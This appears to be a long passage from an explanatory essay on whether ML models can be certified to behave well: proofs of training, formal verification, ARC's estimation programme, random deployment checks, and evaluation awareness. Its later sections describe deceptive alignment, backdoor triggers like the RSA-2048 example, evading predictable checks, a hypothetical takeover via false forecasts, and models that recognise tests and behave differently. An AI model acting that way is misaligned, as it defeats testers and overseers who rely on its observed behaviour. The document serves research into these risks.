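A company could instead prove that it trained the model as promised. It would first publish a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, a kind of fingerprint that prevents it from changing the data later. It would then prove that running a stated training algorithm on that dataset produces the model. A *zero-knowledge proof* would let it do this without revealing the data or the weights.

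A proof of training doesn't bound the model's error. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the company may have used skewed or poor data, deliberately or not. Even with good data and flawless computation, training can get stuck at poor weights. A company could give a valid proof of training even for one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues fitted to random labels.

A proof of training can still be one premise in an argument about how a model generalizes. If the company also shows that its examples were drawn independently from D, and the algorithm has a PAC guarantee, then the guarantee applies to the model. The proof of training establishes only that the company ran the algorithm.

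These proofs also take a long time to produce, because they have to cover every step of training. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate that such a proof would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years, for a standard image classifier trained for 150 passes through its data. They propose proving a property of the finished model instead, which took 89 minutes.

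The property is related to *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Models with low sharpness often generalize better. Tan and colleagues argue that a single measurement can be misleading, because a model may sit in a small flat region surrounded by steep ones. To compute their measure, *directional sharpness*, they start from the finished weights and take a short series of further training steps, each on a fresh random batch of training examples. At each step they divide the square of the sharpness by the loss on that batch. The score is how much this ratio fluctuates, and a low score means the model stayed in a flat region.

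Tan and colleagues report that this score tracks generalization more closely than earlier sharpness measures do. It also flagged overfitted and *backdoored* models that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness missed. A backdoored model misbehaves when a secret trigger appears in the input.

However, they state that the cryptographic proof establishes only the value of the score, not its link to generalization, for which the evidence is experimental. Their main theorem connects the score to the stability of a particular training method near a good setting of the weights, but does not bound the error on new inputs. They also assume that someone has authenticated the dataset, so that the company cannot invent one that makes its model look good. They note that a backdoor whose trigger never occurs under D may not increase the generalization gap, because that gap is defined under D.

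A low score is therefore some evidence of good generalization, but it does not guarantee low error. If customers start to require low scores, companies will have a reason to train for them, which could weaken the link between low scores and good generalization seen in the experiments.

### Proofs for every input in a region

Formal verification treats a trained network as a mathematical formula and proves a property of its output for every input in a stated region. The proven statement does not involve D or D′. If the region contains every input the network will receive in use, the property will hold there, however common or rare each input is.

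The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, works out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two units. The first unit computes *a* + *b* and the second computes *a* − *b*, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The network adds the two units' values, subtracts 0.8, and answers "dog" if the result is positive. We want to prove that it answers "dog" whenever *a* is between 0.6 and 0.8 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3.

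| Quantity | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, *a* + *b* | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Second unit, *a* − *b* | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Output | 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 1.1 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 1.0 |

The output is at least 0.2, so the answer is "dog" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

The true range of the output is narrower, from 0.4 to 0.8, because the two units add up to 2*a* in this region. The interval method gives a wider range because it treats the units as unrelated. The first unit is lowest when *b* is 0.1 and the second when *b* is 0.3, but *b* cannot have both values at once.

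On a larger region, this looseness can prevent a proof. If *a* can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 and *b* from 0 to 0.4, the method gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the output, although the true minimum is 0.2. We can fix this by cutting the range of *b* into four strips of width 0.1 and checking each one separately, which raises the bound to 0.1. But this quickly becomes too slow for larger networks. Halving the range of each of 20 inputs gives about a million pieces, and an image has thousands of inputs.

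Katz and colleagues had an early success in 2017, when they used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Methods have improved since then, but traditional verification still does not scale to the most powerful AI systems (Hammond and Adam-Day, *Neural Interactive Proofs*, 2024).

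### Writing down what "correct" means

Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to write down the property to be proved. For the addition networks this takes one line: the network accepts exactly when the proposed sum equals the sum of the two numbers. A proof of that property would certify a network on every input, including untested ones. For collision avoidance, engineers can write down some requirements in terms of distances and speeds.

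Nobody has a formula for which photographs show a cat, so people who verify image classifiers usually prove something weaker than correctness. They take a labelled photograph and prove that the classifier's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but all of them are near a photograph that somebody has already labelled.

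This kind of proof wouldn't distinguish "cat" from "cat XOR pixel". Turning a red pixel yellow is a large change to one pixel, so it falls outside the region the proof covers, and both hypotheses can pass. A property that let the top-left pixel take any colour would tell them apart, but someone would have to think of including it, and that person could also have tested the model on a photograph with a yellow pixel.

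If the region is too large, the property may be false even for a perfect model, because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The property is even harder to specify for a chatbot, because that would require a mathematical definition of a harmful or dishonest answer.

One way round this is to learn the check from examples. Hammond and Adam-Day consider tasks where it is impractical to turn a written request into a formal specification, such as deciding whether a program fulfils the request. They train a weaker network as a verifier that questions a stronger, untrusted one. The verifier learns from independent labelled examples from one distribution, and the aim is for it to be right on new ones. Whether the verifier can still catch errors on other kinds of input is the same generalization problem.

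Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using interactive proofs to show that a planned AI system fits human wishes without formally specifying those wishes. In PAC verification, labelled examples replace the specification, so such a guarantee would again hold only for the distribution the examples came from.

### Verifying the training run to bound generalization

Verification can also produce a generalization bound, which doesn't require defining a cat. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) starts from *algorithmic stability*, which means that replacing one training example with another barely changes the model's loss on any input. A training example and a fresh example from D are interchangeable, except that the model has trained on only one of them. So if the model is stable, its loss on the training set must be close, on average, to its loss on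 fresh examples.

Stability proofs for neural networks usually have to assume the worst case over all possible datasets, which makes their bounds vacuous. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker instead verify stability for a specific dataset. They track the training run using intervals rather than single numbers, which gives each weight a range guaranteed to contain its final value even if up to *k* training examples were replaced with anything. They then use intervals again to bound how much the loss can vary across those ranges.

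One dataset might be unusually stable, so the proof also has to cover datasets that differ from it in many examples, with less weight on the more distant ones. With 10,000 training examples and the default setting, a dataset that differs in 100 examples gets 37% of the original's weight. Multiplying the largest weighted figure by about 3.9 gives a bound on the generalization gap with 95% confidence.

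These bounds were far tighter than earlier guaranteed bounds. But they become looser as networks get deeper or train for longer, because the intervals widen at each step. In the experiments with language models, the method covered only the training of a small classifier that detected hate speech from the language model's output. The bound also applies to the average gap over training sets from D, not the gap for the particular model someone plans to use. It gives no guarantee if the inputs come from D′.

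### Compact proofs from a model's mechanism

Interval bounds require no understanding of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such understanding leads to better proofs. (*Mechanistic interpretability* means trying to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out.) They trained small Transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible lists.

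The longest kind of proof consists of running the model on every list, which gives the exact accuracy. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes about 16.8 million runs, and each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model mostly attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. This requires checking how much more strongly the model attends to larger numbers than to smaller ones, which can be done over pairs of numbers instead of whole lists.

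Shortening a proof usually loosens its bound, because it must use a worst-case bound for any part of the computation it skips. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate accounts of the mechanism gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was that a trained network's weights contain many small deviations from any simple description of its algorithm. Suppose 10,000 such deviations each shift the output up or down by 0.01. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 1. But a proof based only on their number and size has to allow for a total shift of 100.

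### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, responds to this problem by giving up the demand for proof. Its researchers want to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights, assuming that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could be better than testing. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each has a one-in-a-million probability. If we can see from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Finding that out by random testing would take about 10^18 tests, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million tests in total.

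ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it comes from the structure of the computation and does not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a model takes *n*-bit inputs, and a first analysis of its structure suggests an average output of zero. The model then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A held-out test would put the average output near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^*n*, because nothing in the known structure connects those 100 inputs to the others. If the model does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that fact to have a short explanation, and the estimate becomes accurate once the estimator has that explanation.

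ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every kind of network, some mechanistic method, given a suitable explanation of the network, can estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The conjecture is not fully formal because ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic".

The best result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate such a network's average output without running any inputs through it. For example, a single unit that replaces negative values with zero has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, if its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Sampling would take about 340,000 draws to estimate this average with a typical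 error of 0.001. For a whole network, the method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works forward one layer at a time, tracking the averages, the correlations between units, and some measures of how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, their best methods had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. They prove that for any fixed depth, the method outperforms sampling once the layers are wide enough, but the proof covers only units that compute polynomials.

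The advantage is larger for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output unit would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples are useless for estimating the frequency of events much rarer than one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error below 30% for events of about one in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

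These figures are estimates, with no guarantee for any individual network. The theory bounds the average error over random choices of the weights, but training doesn't choose weights at random. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights move away from their random starting values. AIcrowd, which is hosting a contest with ARC to improve these methods, calls developing them for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

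### A description of the inputs

The method of Wu and colleagues also depends on knowing the exact distribution of the inputs, and nobody can write down a formula for the prompts people will send to a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, accepts that people have to learn about the inputs from samples, since no analysis of a model can reveal how often users ask for homework help. It argues that this is safer than sampling the model's behaviour, because training has heavily optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized the outside world in that way.

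ARC plans to fit a description of the input distribution to real examples and then calculate the model's behaviour on it. For trained networks, ARC hopes to watch the training process and record structure as it forms in the weights. The same account lists what else is missing, including a mathematical definition of good behaviour, so the programme has its own version of the specification problem.

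If all this worked, people could learn how a model behaves on data from a new source without collecting labelled examples there, which the other guarantees in this section do not allow. In the red-pixel example, an engineer could describe a camera that produces yellow pixels and calculate how often the model's answers would change, without any yellow-pixel photographs. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the organization's executive director, gives this as a main reason for the work: someone who understands why a model's predictions are good on the training set could predict when they will get worse on other inputs.

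The essay says it is very likely that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation, but gives a less than 50% chance that finding the explanations is not much harder than training the network. It gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Even a perfect calculation would need a description of the new inputs, so the engineer would still have to suspect that the next camera might produce something other than red.

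## What if a model can tell a check from real use?

An engineer who suspects that the next camera will produce yellow pixels can take one yellow-pixel photograph and see which rule the model learned. This doesn't work if the feature that changes is whether anyone is checking. A hypothesis that gives good answers in tests and different answers everywhere else will pass every test, because any input a tester tries becomes part of a test. More tests only add examples on which it agrees with the rule the tester wants. After three million clean tests, the zero-error rule bounds the failure rate at one in a million for inputs like the tests, but the failure rate in real use could still be 100%.

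The held-out guarantee still holds if test inputs and real inputs are drawn at random from the same source, because then nothing in an input indicates which kind it is. Safety tests of language models seldom meet this condition. Testers often invent the companies and people in their scenarios, and they run most tests before release. A model could use any such difference, like the pixel, to distinguish a test from real use.

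A model is *deceptively aligned* if its goal differs from its designers' and it behaves well under observation because this helps it reach that goal later. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* describes such a model, which behaves normally in training, where bad behaviour would lead to its removal, and pursues its own goal once in use. This is one more hypothesis that fits a tester's data. The model doesn't need a motive to pass, since one with a simple hidden trigger and no goals would pass the same tests.

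### The RSA-2048 example

A comment on that essay quotes Paul Christiano's best-known illustration, which uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two large prime factors nobody has published. Christiano imagines a model that behaves badly if its input contains the two primes and well otherwise. The model can detect the primes without containing them, by multiplying pairs of numbers in its input and comparing each product with RSA-2048.

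If the number were 8,051, a tester who knew the rule could soon find that 83 × 97 triggers it. With RSA-2048, a tester can know the rule and still be unable to produce an input that triggers it. Random testing is very unlikely to help, because a random number of the right length has less than one chance in 10^300 of being one of the primes. But if somebody factors RSA-2048 in ten years and publishes the primes, they could turn up in ordinary inputs.

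The essay calls the example contrived, but treats it as the extreme case of a common problem. A model's behaviour could depend on any sign that testers cannot yet produce, such as evidence of computers more powerful than today's. Penalizing the failures that testers find may not help, because a model can avoid the penalty either by never behaving badly or by behaving badly only on inputs the testers don't cover. Both kinds of model have the same training error.

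One commenter suggested letting testers alter the model's internals, so that "if the primes appear, behave badly" becomes "behave badly". Another replied that a model could contain the condition in an arbitrarily complicated form, and that it generally takes a lot of computation to tell whether two circuits compute the same function. The method could also flag harmless circuits, such as one that predicts what a hostile opponent will do.

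Christiano suggests letting the tester describe an input without producing it, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops this idea. A good model must be able to behave acceptably on every description the rules allow, and a tester must be able to find a description that exposes a bad model. The rules therefore have to exclude descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model do something terrible", because no model could pass them.

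Someone would still have to work out from the model's internals how it would behave on an input that nobody can write down. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophe this way, without needing an example of failure. But for RSA-2048, even a perfect estimate could be falsely reassuring. Any description of likely inputs that people write today will give its prime factors a negligible probability, so the estimated probability of catastrophe will also be negligible.

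### Random checks during use

Testers don't have to imitate real use if they check the model's answers during real use. In 2020 the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated how much this achieves while discussing a proposal by Christiano. He proposed using machine learning to find background assumptions that people judge likely given the training data. A model would then learn to predict the answers people would give if they relied on those assumptions.

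Hubinger thought the main benefit was that people could check any of the model's answers by working out an answer themselves from the same assumptions. If they choose at random which answers to check, they get a representative sample of the model's behaviour in use, whatever its training data were.

Suppose a model answers a million questions in a day, and its operator then picks 10,000 at random and grades the answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate in this sample is within 1.4 percentage points of the error rate for the whole day, at 95% confidence. This holds even if the questions were nothing like the training data. The model can't answer the graded questions differently from the rest, because it answered them all before the operator picked which to grade.

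Shah replied that this is ordinary validation. Random selection splits the deployment data into a checked part and an unchecked part from the same distribution, and the usual i.i.d. theorem then applies. But as with other validation, a model can behave well on only the checked answers if it can predict which ones they will be, perhaps by working out the output of the program that makes the "random" choices.

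Shah gave the example of a model that learns to forecast COVID cases from people's forecasts for randomly chosen days. The model might learn to follow a sensible formula until someone factors RSA-2048, and then to forecast a billion cases so that everyone stays at home while it takes over. Shah asked how checking would prevent this.

Hubinger agreed that checks fail if the model can predict them, but didn't expect true randomness to be hard to obtain. A model whose answers people trust without checking has far more freedom to misbehave than one that faces random checks. Hubinger also suggested training models to justify their answers, so that people could reject an answer whose justification depended on something irrelevant, such as how much time had passed.

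They ended up agreeing that the guarantee needs the checked answers and the other answers in use to come from the same distribution, but that the training data can come from elsewhere. Training data that resemble real use still matter, because they make the model likely to do well on the checks. Shah's summary was that the match between training and validation concerns capabilities, while the match between validation and deployment concerns safety, and Hubinger agreed. They still differed over whether a justification that convinces a person can replace a known correct answer. Shah was surprised that Hubinger wanted to rely on such justifications. Hubinger shared some of the concern but pointed out that other proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, rely on them too.

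Random checks guarantee only average behaviour. In the example above, a single catastrophic answer has a 1% chance of being among the 10,000 that the operator grades, and the operator grades answers only after they have gone out. Checks made before someone factors RSA-2048 also give no bound on the model's behaviour afterwards. The grader must also recognize a bad answer, which is difficult when an action's harm appears only later.

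### The malign-prior argument

The model in the RSA-2048 example is artificial, and a preference for simple hypotheses might seem to rule it out. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* presents an argument, due mainly to Christiano, that such a preference could favour hypotheses that behave well until a prediction matters. It concerns Solomonoff induction, the method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. The argument runs as follows:

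1. Program length is all that counts, so a short program gets a high weight even if it takes trillions of years to run.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, can produce very complex patterns. The essay guesses that 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and which cell to read as the program's output. Its range for universes of this kind is 10 to 1,000 bytes.
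3. Agents with goals evolve in some of these universes and gradually gain control of them.
4. Some of these agents work out that a short program could simulate their universe and read its output from a particular place. By controlling that place, they can influence anyone who makes predictions with the Solomonoff prior.
5. They therefore have a reason to predict our observations accurately, so that their program keeps its weight, and then to give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.
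6. Their program can compete with the honest one. An honest program that simulates our universe also has to specify which observations to output, and this may take many bits. The agents can concentrate on important decisions made with versions of the prior in which their own universe has a short description.

The essay's guess is that the agents multiply their weight by a million to a billion by concentrating on suitable versions of the prior, and by another thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together these are worth 30 to 40 bits of program length. The essay concludes that the agents quite likely control a "non-trivial fraction" of the prior for such decisions.

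If the honest program is *k* bits long, the agents' false predictions can still cause at most about *k* mistakes, but the agents would choose the moment when one mistake does the most damage.

One objection is that "predict correctly, then switch" takes more bits to write than "predict correctly". According to the essay, the program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe, and the agents who evolve there decide to switch, so the switch doesn't have to be written into the program.

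Another objection is that simulating other universes would take enormous computing power, which the agents might prefer to use for something else. According to the essay, this could deter some of them, but others would probably have computing power to spare. A third objection is that agents with different goals would cancel each other out. The reply is that weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest such universe may outweigh the rest.

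Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so the argument might have no practical relevance. A prior that also penalizes running time would give less weight to programs that simulate a universe for billions of years. A neural network that does a fixed amount of computation per answer cannot run such a simulation.

Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of the essay that the threat doesn't depend on simulation. In her version, a powerful AI system reasons that it is probably inside a simulation, estimates what the simulators want, and acts accordingly. The system would need a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out which universes are likely to contain simulators. One reader replied that in people, concrete and vivid motives tend to outweigh obscure hypotheticals, and suggested that an AI system could decline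 to act when its motives conflict. Kosoy answered that a system that paused at every small conflict would always be paused. If it tolerated some conflict, the simulation hypothesis would outweigh the alternatives because it explains many more bits of the system's observations. The reader still found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind.

The figures in the argument are guesses, and no experiment tests its claims about other universes. According to the essay, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit preferences of neural networks. Those are a different kind of prior, so extending the argument to them requires separate evidence.

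### How well do models recognize tests?

Researchers can measure whether present models can tell a test from real use. Accuracy matters because a model that depends on recognizing tests will sometimes get it wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it takes a conversation for real use, and it mistakes one test in ten for real use. Its chance of passing 30 tests in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it mistakes only one test in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching it.

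In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. Each transcript's score was the proportion of answers that indicated a test. They then calculated each model's *AUROC*, which is how often a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model did best.

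These scores are well above chance but far from perfect. In a separate comparison using only real conversations, models classified them as tests about half the time. The identity of the model in the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Li and colleagues add that asking about tests may prompt a model to suspect one, that its answers might not be honest, and that public transcripts may not resemble any company's real traffic.

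Developers usually report instead how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Another AI model typically searches the first model's written reasoning for such remarks. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made them in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its previous models. Rates are often lower elsewhere, staying below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

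A low rate of such remarks doesn't show that a model fails to recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared two versions of Claude Opus, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, relay the results:

| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
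| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at the last column would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests.

Researchers have therefore looked for signs of test recognition in models' internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from real ones (AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer). But the signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer of every model.

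To find out whether such signals reveal unspoken recognition, researchers need to know when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. They tried ten simple classifiers of internal activity and two other families of methods, without supplying the symbol's meaning. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

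But the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared on nearly 100% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of harmful requests from a standard safety test and 15% of real conversations. When the instructions stated that the conversation was an evaluation, it appeared on 94% of the same harmful requests. Without that statement, the model seems to have responded mainly to whether the text looked like an exam question.

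### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model can recognize a test and still behave as it would in real use, just as a network can detect a yellow pixel and still answer "cat". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that how well a model recognizes tests does not determine whether it changes its behavior in response, or how well it can control that response.

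In some clear cases, models do behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios that tempted it to do so. So the original test results had made the model look better behaved than it was without that awareness.

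A test can also make a model look worse than it is in use. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, report that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences.

The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which Donnelly and colleagues cite. Knecht and colleagues added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of eight open models, or removed such remarks, and measured how the models' answers changed on four benchmarks. Remarks inserted a third of the way through the reasoning had almost no effect. Remarks inserted at the start raised the share of noncommittal answers to political questions by 11 percentage points. The models may largely settle on an answer before they mention a test.

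This experiment covered only awareness that the model stated, and deleting a remark may not remove the recognition behind it. Editing the reasoning can also reveal to the model that it is in an experiment. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models can distinguish their own earlier output from inserted or edited text at rates better than chance.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, it saw so much awareness of tests that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment for this reason. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* also reports that studies of the internal activity of Claude Mythos,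 a later Anthropic model, showed it recognizing tests and changing its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning.

### How likely are such hypotheses?

Researchers can train a model to behave differently in tests. Hua and colleagues trained one to add a particular kind of annotation to the code it wrote only when it detected an evaluation. This shows that networks can represent such rules, but not that ordinary training produces them. Nobody has measured how often ordinary training does so, and estimates therefore rest largely on views about inductive bias.

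*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives deception "a pretty good chance" of arising and describes two ways it could happen. A model might influence its own training to preserve its goal. Or a simpler wrong goal, combined with good behaviour under observation, might be easier to learn than the right goal, because human values are complicated. The essay warns that its author is not confident of the conclusions.

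Training may also be unlikely to produce such rules. According to Aaronson and colleagues, learners should prefer rules that depend on fewer features, and a rule that depends on whether anyone is checking uses an extra one. That preference is weak if a model already tracks the feature for other purposes, as many language models seem to. Christiano has argued that training can make part of a model competent only if that part does something on the training data. A competent but hidden bad behaviour should therefore leave traces in the model's internal activity during training, even if its outputs look perfect.

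METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not be hiding misaligned goals. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR rated its agreement "Uncertain" because artificial scenarios are less informative when a model can recognize them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", a change it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating covers every way alignment could fail, so the probability of deceptive alignment alone could be much lower.
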